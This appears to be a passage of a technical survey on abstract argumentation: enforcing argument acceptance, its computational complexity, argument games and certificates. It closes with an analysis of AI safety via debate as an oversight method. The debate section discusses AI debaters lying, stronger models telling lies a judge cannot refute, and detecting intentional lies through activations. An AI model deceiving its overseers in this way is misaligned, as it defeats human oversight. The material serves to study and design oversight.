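Baumann suggests planning a dialogue around the minimum number of changes needed to get an argument accepted. A participant who would be content with any of several outcomes can aim for the one that needs the fewest changes, and can ignore counterarguments that don't raise that number. In the four-argument case, if somebody told the judge that the program had crashed on a third machine too, this new attack on D would leave the minimum for C at 1, since the team could still attack B. Adding F would raise it to 2. The labels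 alone don't determine this minimum. Baumann gives two graphs with the same single preferred extension, where enforcing the same rejected argument takes one change in the first graph and two in the second.

### Changing attacks that are already there

Participants can also dispute existing attacks. If they can remove old attacks as well as add arguments, they can enforce any set. The formula then also covers sets with internal conflicts, and adds one to the count for each internal attack that must be removed. In Baumann's opening example, a speaker wants three particular arguments accepted. This takes one change if the speaker can question an old attack and two if the speaker can only make additions. It is impossible if the new arguments cannot attack old ones.

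In 2015 Coste-Marquis and colleagues proposed a version of enforcement in which the arguments are fixed and only the attacks can change. Wallner, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2017), in *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Extension Enforcement in Abstract Argumentation*, justify it by noting that in practice speakers leave premises unstated. Whoever builds the graph has to guess them, so some recorded attacks may be mistaken.

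With fixed arguments, even strict enforcement is always possible for a nonempty set, because one can delete every attack and then add attacks from each member of the set to every argument outside it. Far fewer changes are usually enough, and the minimum number depends on the semantics. The table shows the changes needed to make {C} by itself an extension in the graph with C, B, D and E.

| {C} has to be | Fewest changes | One way to do it |
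|---|---|---|
| admissible | 1 | C attacks B |
| a complete, grounded or preferred extension | 2 | remove B's attack on C; E attacks itself |
| a stable extension | 3 | C attacks B, D and E |

The second row needs two changes. E has no attackers at first, so it belongs to every complete extension until something attacks it, and attacking E does not protect C from B.

Enforcement can also target verdicts on individual arguments. *Status enforcement* means finding the fewest changes to the attacks that make all the wanted arguments accepted and all the unwanted ones not accepted. In the credulous version, each wanted argument must be in at least one extension and no unwanted argument can be in any. The wanted arguments do not have to share an extension, so this version can succeed even when two of them attack each other.

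Changing the semantics can also get a claim accepted, without any change to the graph. Baumann and colleagues compare this to trying a case under civil instead of criminal law, which requires different evidence. For example, a skeptical judge who switches from the grounded to the preferred semantics can sometimes accept an argument that was undecided before.

### How hard it is to find the cheapest change

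If any addition is allowed, checking the set for internal conflicts is enough to tell whether non-strict enforcement is possible. Finding the fewest changes that enforce the set is harder. To classify this problem, Wallner and colleagues ask whether at most k changes to the attacks can enforce the set when the arguments are fixed. Except in the strict stage case, each entry other than P means that the problem is complete for that class.

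| Semantics | Strict | Non-strict |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible | P | NP |
| Stable | P | NP |
| Complete | NP | NP |
| Grounded | NP | NP |
| Preferred | Σ₂ᵖ | NP |
| Semi-stable | Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Stage | between coNP and Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ |

Strict enforcement is easy for admissible sets because the whole set is given in advance. The program removes the attacks inside the set, then adds one attack on each attacker that the set doesn't already attack. Each change is necessary, so the result is optimal. In the non-strict version, the program also has to search for the rest of the extension. When no changes are allowed (k = 0), the non-strict question for a single argument is whether it is credulously accepted, which is already NP-complete under most of these semantics.

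Enforcement is surprisingly hard under the grounded semantics, given that a grounded extension can be computed in polynomial time. Niskanen, Wallner and Järvisalo note this contrast between accepting arguments and changing the graph in *Extension Enforcement under Grounded Semantics in Abstract Argumentation*. The difficulty comes from choosing which attacks to change. To prove this, Wallner and colleagues translate a logical formula with n variables into a graph in which each variable has two arguments, "true" and "false", that attack each other. Removing one of the two attacks makes one of the arguments accepted, which amounts to choosing a truth value. A budget of n changes allows one removal per variable. The parts of the graph that check the formula occur in n + 1 copies, so n changes leave at least one copy intact. The changes can therefore enforce the target arguments exactly when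 some choice of truth values makes the formula true.

For strict enforcement under the complete semantics, the program has to make the set defend all its own members and no other arguments. Under the preferred semantics, it must also ensure that no larger admissible set contains this one. Having to rule out every larger set raises the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Status enforcement can be harder still, since its skeptical version under the preferred semantics is Σ₃ᵖ-complete.

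Wallner and colleagues solve these problems with maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), a version of SAT in which a solution must satisfy every hard constraint and break as few soft constraints as possible. The hard constraints require the desired set to be part of an extension. Each ordered pair of arguments has one soft constraint, which is broken if an attack from the first to the second is added or removed. The best solution therefore enforces the desired set with the fewest changes.

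For problems on the second level, the program uses counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, as Baumeister and colleagues did for incomplete frameworks. For strict enforcement under the preferred semantics, it first solves the easier problem of strict enforcement under the complete semantics. *Pakota* (Niskanen, Wallner and Järvisalo, 2016) describes an open system that implements these methods for both extension and status enforcement.

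The 2017 experiments used random graphs in which each possible attack had a 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being present. The set to enforce contained between 5% and 30% of the arguments. Each graph size had 400 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds per problem.

- On the NP-complete problems, the program solved most cases with 350 arguments in under one second when it used the solver Open-WBO. The commercial solver CPLEX was typically slower, but it finished more of the problems within the time limit.
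- For strict enforcement under the preferred semantics, most cases with 175 arguments took less than one second, even though this problem is on the second level.
- Under the stage semantics, the program ran out of time on most cases with only 25 arguments. Its easier version required little more than removing the attacks inside the set, so it had to try too many graphs.

### Arguments that must work whatever the other side has

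So far, the team has known the whole graph it wants to change, but in practice it may have to prepare its case before it knows which objections will come up. In 2018 Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis introduced *control argumentation frameworks* for this situation. As Baumann and colleagues explain, such a framework has a fixed part that certainly exists, an uncertain part that the agent (here, the team) cannot influence, and a control part from which the agent can choose. The agent looks for a *configuration*, or choice of control arguments, that gets the target accepted in every completion of the uncertain part.

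Suppose C, B and D are fixed, E and F are uncertain, and the team can use G ("the current version encrypts passwords") and N ("the bug has been fixed"). The table gives C's label under the grounded semantics.

| Configuration | Neither E nor F | Only E | Only F | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | in | out | out | out |
| G | in | out | in | out |
| N | in | in | out | out |
| G and N | in | in | in | in |

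Only the last configuration works in every completion, so the team should present both arguments, even though one or both may turn out to be unnecessary.

Ordinary enforcement by a strong expansion is the special case with no uncertain part and one control argument against each old argument. Uncertainty makes the problem harder, because a single configuration must get the target accepted in every completion. The problem is in Σ₂ᵖ under the grounded semantics and in Σ₃ᵖ under the preferred semantics, where testing for acceptance requires a further search in each completion. Later work developed algorithms and studied a weaker requirement, that the target be accepted in at least one completion. This version is in NP under the grounded semantics, because a single search can look for the configuration and the completion together.

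Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis applied the idea to automated negotiation in 2019. Each agent models what the other believes as a control argumentation framework. To get an offer accepted, an agent looks for an argument for the offer that the other agent would accept in every completion, first without control arguments and then with them. If the other agent replies with an argument that was missing from the model, the first agent updates the model and tries again. In experiments, control arguments raised the rate of agreement even when much of the model was uncertain. The method assumes that the model may be incomplete but contains nothing false.

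Enforcement can itself create uncertainty, because several equally small changes may work. With C, B, D and E in the graph, N could attack either B or E. Mailly's constrained incomplete frameworks can represent this choice in a single structure, with both attacks marked as uncertain and a formula requiring that exactly one of them exists. C is accepted in both completions. Without the formula, there would also be a completion with neither attack, in which C would be rejected.

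### What the cost measures

The minimum cost measures how close a verdict is to reversal if people can add any argument. It depends only on the graph, not on whether anyone could honestly make the necessary argument. Suppose the program has a bug that made it crash on both machines, and nobody has fixed it. Then N is false, and there is no sound argument against B or E. The cost of getting C accepted is still 1, which makes a correct and final verdict look fragile.

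The measure is even less informative about accepted claims. It is always 1, however well a claim's supporters have defended it, because adding a single unattacked argument can overturn any accepted claim.

A more realistic minimum would allow only the arguments that are available. This restriction can raise the minimum or make enforcement impossible, but it can never lower the minimum. If the argumentation universe contains only the six arguments of the running example, and the judge has heard C, B, D and E, only F and G are left. Neither can get C accepted, so the minimum for C is infinite instead of 1.

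Counting attacks can also make a verdict look more secure than it is. If B and F both rest on the same tester's report, the single reply "that report is about a different program" attacks both. This counts as two attacks, although the team needs only one fact. Baumann and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which an attack on one argument should also count against every larger argument that contains it. An abstract graph omits these connections, so Wallner proposes adding constraints that restore them and rule out changes that make no sense.

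The relevant cost in an AI debate depends on the judge. If the judge can recognize false arguments, a debater has to find a sound one, and the restricted cost applies. If the judge cannot, a debater can invent whatever argument is needed, and a verdict that one more attack would reverse really is fragile.

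## Proving a verdict from part of the graph

A judge can sometimes be sure of a verdict without seeing the whole graph. Suppose the release team can use N, the unattacked argument that the bug has been fixed. N attacks B, so B is out whether or not D and E exist. As long as G also defeats F, the judge can accept C without asking about the second test machine. Argument games show exactly how much of the graph the judge has to know.

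### The rules of the game

In an argument game, a proponent defends a claim and an opponent attacks it. Caminada and Dunne (2019), in *Strong admissibility revisited*, give the rules of the Standard Grounded Game, which they believe was the first such game for the grounded semantics:

1. The proponent opens with the claim.
2. The opponent replies with an argument that attacks the proponent's last argument.
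3. The proponent replies with an argument that attacks the opponent's last argument, and may not use the same argument twice.
4. A player who cannot move loses.

In the six-argument graph without N, the game for C can go two ways. If the opponent attacks with F, the proponent answers with G, and the opponent is stuck. If the opponent attacks with B, the proponent has to answer with D, the opponent plays E, and the proponent is stuck. The opponent can choose B, so the proponent cannot be sure of winning.

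With N in the graph, the proponent can answer B with N and F with G, and wins either way. This plan is a winning strategy, meaning it has a reply to every possible attack and wins every resulting line of play. A claim is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy for it.

The grounded extension grows in rounds. When a claim enters, each of its attackers is attacked by an argument that entered in an earlier round, and the proponent always replies with one of these earlier arguments. The round number falls with every reply, so the proponent never repeats an argument and eventually ends the game by playing one that nothing attacks. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) uses a falling rank of this kind to build a dialogue tree for any argument in the grounded extension. Conversely, in a winning strategy every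 line ends with an unattacked argument by the proponent. That argument is in, so the opponent's argument before it is out. Repeating this step back up the tree shows that the claim is in.

The ban on repetition stops the players from going around a cycle forever, as they otherwise could with the two arguments in the Nixon diamond. With the ban, the proponent loses, as it should, because neither argument is in the grounded extension. But both arguments are undecided, so losing the game for a claim does not show that the claim is out. To show that, somebody has to win the game for one of its attackers. In the graph without N, a player who defends B can do this, since D is B's only attacker and E answers it.

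*On the Structure of Game Provenance and its Applications* (2024) treats the framework as a game board, on which each move goes from an argument to one of its attackers. An accepted argument is a lost position for the player who has to attack it, a rejected argument is a won position, and an undecided one is a draw. Programs that solve such games can therefore also compute the grounded extension. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) explains that a model checker, which tests whether a system satisfies a logical formula, can also look for a winning strategy.

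### The whole tree, a strategy and a single play

Suppose the graph below a claim has six levels, every argument above the lowest level has ten attackers of its own, and those on the lowest level have none. A strategy has to cover all ten attacks at each of the opponent's three turns, but it needs only one reply to each attack.

| | Lines of play | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tree | 1,000,000 | 1,111,111 |
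| One strategy for the proponent | 1,000 | 2,221 |
| One play | 1 | 7 |

The number of lines in the strategy is the square root of the number in the whole tree. The strategy contains only 0.2% of the arguments, but it proves that the claim is in.

This proof needs a complete list of attackers for each of the 1,111 arguments that the proponent relies on, including the 1,000 at the bottom, where the list is empty. It needs only one working reply to each of the opponent's arguments. In the dispute over the program, the judge has to know that only B and F attack C, and that nothing attacks N or G.

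A single play proves much less. Without N, C is out, but the proponent still wins if the opponent chooses F. With N, the proponent has a winning strategy but can still lose by answering B with D. Prakken (2001), in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*, warns that such mistakes can lose the dispute when each player may reply only once to each move. If players may go back and try another reply, they can correct mistakes, but the dispute becomes longer.

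An AI debate can amount to a single play, and how much that play shows depends on the opponent. If one of the 1,000 lines in the proponent's strategy contained an attack without an answer, an opponent who chose attacks at random would find it in one play out of 1,000, while one who knew the graph would find it every time.

A program looking for a strategy can prune the tree. Once it has found a reply that works, it can skip the alternatives, and once it has found an attack that no reply defeats, it can skip the other attacks. If it tries N first against B, it never has to look at D or E. How much it can skip depends on whether it tries the arguments that work early.

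Baroni, Giacomin and Liao label arguments "don't care" if the judge leaves them unevaluated on purpose, and "undecided" if their evaluation ends without a decision. Using "undecided" for both would be misleading. The judge skipped E, for example, but nothing attacks E, so a full evaluation would label it "in".

### Small certificates

The proponent's arguments in a winning strategy form a *strongly admissible* set, in which no argument depends on itself for its defense. Formally, a set is strongly admissible if each member is defended by a strongly admissible subset that does not contain that member. The empty set is strongly admissible and serves as the base case of this recursive definition.

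In the release example, {C, G, N} is strongly admissible, because the empty set defends G and N, and {G, N} defends C. In the Nixon diamond, each argument forms an admissible set by itself, but neither set is strongly admissible, because each argument's only defender is itself.

The grounded extension is the strongly admissible set that contains all the others. Any strongly admissible set that contains C is therefore a certificate that C is in the grounded extension. To check a certificate, a program starts from the empty set and keeps adding the members of the certificate that the current set defends. The certificate is valid if every member is eventually added. According to Caminada and Dunne, this takes on the order of n² steps for a graph with n arguments.

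A certificate also shows which new arguments the judge can ignore. As long as nobody finds a new attack on C, G or N, C stays in. If someone attacks E, the judge does not have to recompute any labels.

A certificate presented through the Standard Grounded Game can be very long, because the same arguments recur in different lines. In an example from Caminada and Dunne, the claim stands above an odd number of layers with two arguments each. Both arguments in the first layer attack the claim. Below that, both arguments in the next layer attack each of the proponent's arguments, while each of the opponent's has only one attacker. A single unattacked argument defeats both arguments in the last layer. With three layers, the proponent's strategy has four lines. With 39 layers, the graph has only 80 arguments, but the strategy has more than a million (2²⁰) lines.

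The *Grounded Discussion Game* avoids this repetition by letting the opponent concede arguments and retract objections. The opponent may concede an argument only after retracting every attack on it, and may retract an attack only after conceding an argument that defeats it. If any argument is used twice as a claim or an objection, the discussion ends and the opponent wins.

In the release example, the proponent asserts C and the opponent objects with B. The proponent answers with N. Nothing attacks N, so the opponent concedes N, retracts B and objects with F. The proponent answers with G, and the opponent concedes G, retracts F and concedes C. This takes ten moves, two for each of the five arguments.

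The proponent can always win a discussion of an accepted claim this way with two moves per argument, so the 39-layer example takes 160 moves. One win is enough to prove the claim, unlike in the standard game, because the opponent has to retract every attack before conceding. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a program that presents the same kind of exchange in natural language.

The shortest discussion uses the smallest certificate, where size includes both the accepted arguments and the attackers they defeat. Caminada and Dunne (2020), in *Minimal Strong Admissibility*, show that deciding whether a certificate of at most a given size exists is NP-complete, and that checking whether a certificate is the smallest is coNP-complete. Both results hold even for graphs without cycles, where finding a certificate of any size is easy.

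The proof again translates a formula into a graph. Each variable has two unattacked arguments, "true" and "false". The claim has one attacker for each bracket of the formula and one for each variable. A truth-value argument defeats the attacker for its variable and the attackers for the brackets it makes true. Using both arguments for every variable always defends the claim. A certificate that uses only one argument per variable defends the claim exactly when those choices make the whole formula true.

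Even guaranteeing a set at most, say, ten times the smallest size is NP-hard, as Caminada and Harikrishnan (2022) note in *Strong Admissibility, a Tractable Algorithmic Approach (proofs)*, so their program offers no such guarantee. It labels arguments upward from the unattacked ones until it reaches the claim, then removes those the claim does not need. In their tests, the certificates were only slightly larger than the smallest possible, and the program ran about ten times faster than an exact method. But the program starts from a known graph. A certificate that is easy for the judge to check may still have required someone else to search far more of the graph.

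### Disputes that have to be long

Credulous acceptance under the preferred semantics also has certificates, since any admissible set containing the claim is enough to prove it. Showing that no such set exists can take much longer. *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes* (Dunne and Bench-Capon, 2001) measures the difference for a game in which a defender tries to build an admissible set around the claim. When one attack fails, the challenger can return to an earlier argument and attack it differently. The defender can withdraw a failed defense and start again, but may not reuse a failed combination of arguments.

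If the claim is accepted, the shortest dispute takes two moves for each argument other than the claim in the smallest suitable admissible set. For example, when the judge has heard only C, B and D, that set is {C, D}, so the shortest dispute has two moves, B and D. In some frameworks where the claim is not accepted, the number of moves in every complete dispute is exponential in the number of arguments.

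Dunne and Bench-Capon prove this by building graphs from contradictions, which are formulas that no choice of truth values can make true. They show how to turn any dispute that defeats the claim into a proof that the formula is a contradiction, with few extra steps. Their proof system lacks the *cut rule*, which lets a proof establish an intermediate result once and reuse it. Alasdair Urquhart had already shown that some contradictions require exponentially long proofs without this rule, so the corresponding disputes must be exponentially long too.

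This result covers only one protocol. Players who could establish intermediate results and reuse them might finish some of these disputes much sooner. But unless NP equals coNP, no protocol whose moves a program can check quickly has short disputes for every rejected claim, because a short dispute would be a quickly checkable proof that no admissible set contains the claim.

A time limit can therefore favor the defender. If a dispute over one of these graphs stops after a hundred moves, the defender may still have combinations left to try, although none of them can work.

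### Justified now or warranted in the end

A judge who has to stop early needs a standard for assessing the verdict. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two, as Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues (2018) recount in *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures*. A belief is *justified* if the reasoning behind it so far is correct, even if further reasoning will overturn it. It is *warranted* if an ideal reasoner with unlimited time and resources, starting from the same information, would end up believing it.

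Suppose the judge has heard C, B and D, and the log of a second crash is already in the file, but nobody has noticed that it undermines D. The judge is justified in accepting C, but C is not warranted, because an ideal reasoner would read the log and find E. If the second test has not taken place yet, E depends on information that Pollock's ideal reasoner does not have either. A warranted belief can still turn out to be false when new evidence arrives.

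Warrant explains what is wrong with accepting C before reading the log, even if the judge has made no mistake so far. It is less useful for deciding when to stop, because the judge usually cannot tell whether a justified belief is also warranted. An argument that nobody has challenged may still be challenged later. Researchers can still use warrant to compare stopping rules by counting, on graphs they know completely, how often each rule's early verdict agrees with the final one.

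Ronald Loui put more weight on the process in a 1998 paper that Prakken calls groundbreaking. For Loui, reasoners with limited resources construct their conclusions through dispute, and a well-designed dispute can give them good reason to rely on the result even if they stop before an ideal reasoner would.

The time limit could then determine the verdict, for example by ending the dispute before anyone raises E. Defenders of bounded dispute can reply that a good protocol gives each side a reason to look for weak points in the other's case. If a capable opponent had time to search for an answer to D and found none, that is evidence that D has no easily found answer. This reply fails if the opponent was careless, had no access to the log or did not want to win.

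The protocol should also fit the decision. Prakken reports that Loui and Gerard Vreeswijk both made this point. When time is short, allowing only one reply to each move pushes the players to use their strongest arguments. When quality matters more, the players should be able to try several replies.

Prakken gives two formal tests for such protocols. A protocol is *sound* if, whenever the proponent wins, the information introduced so far supports the claim. It is *fair* if, whenever that information supports the claim, the proponent can win any continuation in which nobody adds anything new. Fairness covers only claims that have a strategy with finitely many lines. Both tests compare the verdict only with what the players have said, so a sound and fair protocol can still produce a verdict that E would reverse. Some civil courts accept this consequence and treat arguments that neither party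 raised as legally irrelevant.

Another approach gives distant arguments less weight. Pu, Luo and Luo (2015), in *Some Supplementaries to The Counting Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, assign each argument a strength between 0 and 1, based on its direct and indirect attackers and defenders. Together, the arguments at distance k from a claim contribute at most αᵏ to its strength, where α is a number below 1. Because the contributions alternate in sign and never grow with distance, leaving out everything beyond distance k changes the claim's strength by at most αᵏ⁺¹. With α = 0.9, exploring the graph to distance 43 guarantees an error of at most 0.01.

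This gives the judge a definite stopping point, but only by assuming that distant arguments matter less. Under Dung's semantics, E can reverse the verdict by itself even though it is three attacks away from C.

### When exploration can never finish

Some argument graphs are infinite. Suppose a₂ attacks a₁, a₃ attacks a₂, and so on forever. Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues mention the dispute over whether the chicken or the egg came first as an example. Every argument in this graph has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and a₁ is undecided. A judge who evaluates only the explored part alternates between accepting and rejecting a₁ as each new argument is added, and so never reaches the correct verdict.

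A judge who insists on a winning strategy avoids this mistake, because the proponent never reaches an argument without attackers. But this judge never gets an answer. Many systems prevent such disputes. One approach forbids a new argument in a line if all its premises occur in earlier arguments of that line. This cuts the chicken-and-egg dispute to two arguments but doesn't resolve the question.

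In *Complexity in Finitary Argumentation (Extended Version)*, Andrews and San Mauro (2025) focus on infinite frameworks in which each argument has finitely many attackers and a program can list them all. If a claim is in the grounded extension of such a framework, a program that keeps searching will eventually find a finite winning strategy for it. If the claim is not, the search may go on forever, and no program can detect every such case.

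Credulous acceptance under the complete and stable semantics works the other way round. A program can eventually confirm that a claim is *not* accepted, but no general method can confirm that it is. In the endless chain, a₁ belongs to the stable extension {a₁, a₃, a₅, …}, but no finite part of the chain proves this, because the next argument might have an attacker that nothing defeats.

These results depend on having complete lists of attackers. Andrews and San Mauro give an example in which argument n attacks argument m if program m halts after exactly n steps. Each argument has at most one attacker, and checking whether one given argument attacks another is easy. But finding out whether an argument has an attacker means finding out whether a program ever halts, which no general method can do. A judge could rule out a million possible attackers and still not know whether the argument has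 one.

If an argument can have infinitely many attackers, even the round-by-round construction can miss members of the grounded extension. Suppose objections B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on all attack a claim, and it takes k rounds to defeat Bₖ. Every objection is eventually labeled out, but after any finite number of rounds infinitely many are not yet out, so the claim is never labeled in. The claim still belongs to the grounded extension, because that extension contains every argument it defends. The proponent can win every play, but the full strategy has infinitely many lines.

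*Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) gives a condition, called ω-continuity, under which the finite rounds together produce the whole grounded extension. The condition holds when every argument has finitely many attackers. Andrews and San Mauro report that without that restriction, no finite computation provides useful evidence in general about whether to accept an argument.

An infinite graph with a regular pattern can be much easier, because a judge can reach a verdict by reasoning about the pattern without hearing the arguments one at a time. The rule "each argument has the next one as its only attacker" describes the whole endless chain and is enough to show that every argument in it is undecided. Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues use finite automata, simple machines that recognize patterns in strings of symbols, to describe many infinite frameworks. Several questions that are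 easy for finite graphs remain decidable for frameworks described this way. Belardinelli, Grossi and Maudet also studied dialogues on infinite frameworks, using a logic of strategies and a method for recognizing when two systems behave alike.

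## Why an AI debate may show the judge only one line of argument

The judge in an AI debate sees a single play of an argument game, which proves much less than a winning strategy would. Supporters of debate argue that a play between two strong opponents is still good evidence about the moves neither made.

### The 2018 debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

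1. Two AI systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks a winner, for example the debater who said the most useful true thing.

The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's. It is mainly used in training, where a model debates a copy of itself, much as Go programs play themselves, and learns from the judge's decisions. After training, developers can ask the model for an answer without a debate. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy. Irving and colleagues regard whether lying is harder as an empirical question for each setting.

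The first example in "AI safety via debate" is about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the one before it, so the debate is a single chain. Nobody lists the beaches in Bali or the summer temperatures in Alaska. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

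The debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure after hearing about Bali only by forgetting about the passport.

In AI debate, a debater has to refute only one of the other side's points, whereas a team in a human debating competition loses credit for every point it leaves unanswered. The AI debate rule fits Dung's semantics, where one undefeated objection is enough to keep a claim from being accepted, so the claim's opponent can concentrate on its best objection. The rule works less well when many weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong case. In such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state how confident they are in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater who made it overstated that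 confidence.

### What the judge can infer from a missing reply

In the dispute over the program, suppose the opponent of release attacks C with B, the proponent answers with D, and the opponent resigns. If E, the crash on a second machine, existed, the opponent could have won by raising it. Since the opponent didn't raise it, the judge can infer that E probably doesn't exist.

The opponent's silence about F, the unencrypted passwords, does not show that F doesn't exist, because the opponent could pursue only one objection to C and chose B. But a perfect opponent would have started with F if F would have won, so either F doesn't exist or G defeats it. The resignation therefore rules out five of the graph's eight completions and leaves exactly the three in which C is accepted. The judge can accept C without knowing which of the three is real.

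Likewise, if the opponent raises E and the proponent resigns, the judge can infer that the proponent had no answer to E and no better reply to B than D. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professional Go players. The amateur can't evaluate the moves, but the winner is probably the better player.

Real opponents are imperfect, so the strength of the inference depends on how likely the opponent was to raise E if E existed. Suppose the judge initially thinks E is as likely to exist as not. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities if the opponent doesn't mention E.

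| Chance that the opponent would raise an existing E | Probability that E exists, given silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

A high chance requires several things at once:

- **Opposed interests.** An opponent that gains by keeping quiet about E may do so. The debaters may also give the same answer, and then neither attacks it. Even that can be informative, because a debater that knew of E could have won by answering "not safe".
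- **Equal skill.** A much stronger proponent could tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Training a model against a copy of itself prevents this. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.
- **The ability to find the best reply.** Equal skill is not enough for this, since two copies of a weak model may both miss E.
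- **A judge who can settle the last statement.** If the judge would wrongly dismiss E, the opponent has no reason to raise it. If the judge would believe a false report of a second crash, the opponent can win whether or not the crash happened.

### Three ways to treat arguments that nobody raised

Suppose again that the judge has heard only C, B and D. The judge can handle E, F and G in at least three ways. The judge can treat them as absent, which amounts to computing the grounded extension of the explored part. The judge can accept C only if it is accepted in every completion. Or the judge can ask what the opponent's silence shows. The verdicts differ depending on why the debate stopped.

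| Treatment of E, F and G | The opponent resigns after D | Time runs out after D |
|---|---|---|
| absent | accept C | accept C |
| present or absent in any combination | leave C open | leave C open |
| inferred from silence | accept C | leave C open |

The first method ignores the reason for stopping, so it makes the judge equally confident in both cases. The second is the safest, but it is too strict for an open-ended debate, because hardly any verdict is stable if people can still add any argument. The third gives the judge a usable answer, but only if the assumptions about the debaters hold.

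Inferring from silence rules out completions, just as adding a formula to a constrained incomplete framework does. Here the formula is "E is absent, and either F is absent or G is present". This formula is a guess about how a player behaves, whereas a dependency such as "F and G come from the same report" describes how the arguments are connected in the world. If the guess is wrong, the judge may rule out the true completion. A judge who demands acceptance in every completion avoids that risk with the listed unknowns.

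Completions also don't represent a player's choice of which existing arguments to show. In a debate, E can exist and stay hidden. A capable opponent is most likely to raise E when it would change the verdict, so the opponent's silence is strong evidence that E doesn't exist if E would be decisive, but almost no evidence otherwise. If N had already defeated B, for example, the opponent would have no reason to mention E, and the judge could conclude nothing about the second machine from the opponent's silence.

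Researchers have begun to combine Dung's theory with language models. For example, *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses grounded extensions. But researchers do not yet seem to have applied incomplete frameworks to AI debate in a similar way.

### Listeners with time for only two arguments

Economists studied inference from silence long before AI debate. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a debate over five facts, each of which favors one of two sides, so there are 32 equally likely states. A listener wants to rule for the side that most of the facts favor. Both debaters know all five facts and cannot lie about them, but the listener has time to hear only two. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that lead to the fewest wrong verdicts.

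| Rules of the debate | Wrong verdicts in 32 states |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two facts, and any two are enough to win | 10 |
| One debater presents two facts, under the best rule | 4 |
| Both present one fact at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| One presents a fact and the other replies with one, under the best rule | 3 |

The best rule for a debate with a reply treats some replies as weaker than others, although all five facts carry equal weight. If the first debater opens with fact 1, the second can win only by replying with fact 2. If the second replies with fact 3 instead, the listener infers that fact 2 favors the first debater, who then has two of the three settled facts. The other two facts are unknown, and the first debater has the majority in three of their four possible combinations. A listener who took the two statements at face value would think the sides were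 even.

People seem to reason in a similar way. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a dispute over which of two television channels was better. The other side had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programs, and the students could answer with a report on either Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% chose Wednesday, although the day did not affect the quality of the evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein explain that listeners take a distant reply, such as Thursday's, as an admission that the debater had no closer one.

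If the first debater may also make claims without proving them, a debate can be designed that never produces a wrong verdict. The first debater names three facts that it says favor its side, and the second wins if it can show that one of them does not. The listener has to check at most one fact. If the first debater's side has the majority, it can name three facts that do favor it, and the second debater cannot refute any of them. Otherwise, any three facts it names include at least one that does not favor its side, and the second debater knows which one to challenge.

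Irving and colleagues tested a similar idea with images. They trained a small image classifier to act as the judge and recognize handwritten digits from only four or six pixels. Two search programs then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The programs could not change the pixels.

| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, lie can change | Honest side wins, lie fixed in advance |
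|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Even though a liar picked half of the pixels, the judge did better than with the same number of random pixels. Making the liar name a false digit before the first move helped even more. Part of this gain came from an easier task, since the judge then had to compare only two digits instead of ten. But the honest side had to beat all nine possible lies to get credit for an image.

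The order of moves also affected the result. With six pixels and no lie fixed in advance, the honest side won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. For debates in words, Irving and colleagues suggest holding two debates with the order reversed, or letting both sides speak at the same time.

### What debate can decide in theory

To find out which questions debate could settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program. A judge working alone can decide the questions in P. If one debater supplies evidence for the judge to check, the judge can decide the questions in NP. If Alice makes a statement and Bob replies, the judge can decide the questions in Σ₂ᵖ, because Alice needs a statement that wins against every reply. Each further statement adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy.

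Debate with optimal play decides every question in PSPACE if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question. PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes the whole polynomial hierarchy, and therefore all the problems about acceptance, stability, relevance and enforcement in finite graphs discussed so far.

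The proof uses formulas whose variables alternate between "there is" and "for all". Every problem in PSPACE translates into a formula of this kind. The earlier example is true when exactly one of x and y is true. Alice wants it to be true and Bob wants it to be false. If Alice chooses x and then Bob chooses y, Bob wins by copying Alice's choice, so no value of x makes the formula true for every y. If Bob chooses first, Alice wins by choosing the opposite. In both cases, the judge only has to put the two chosen values into the formula. With 100 variables, the judge would still evaluate only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible lines.

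Debate cannot decide anything beyond PSPACE under these rules. A program could work out who wins by trying every line in turn. This might take exponential time, but the program would need to store only the current line and a few notes about each step in it.

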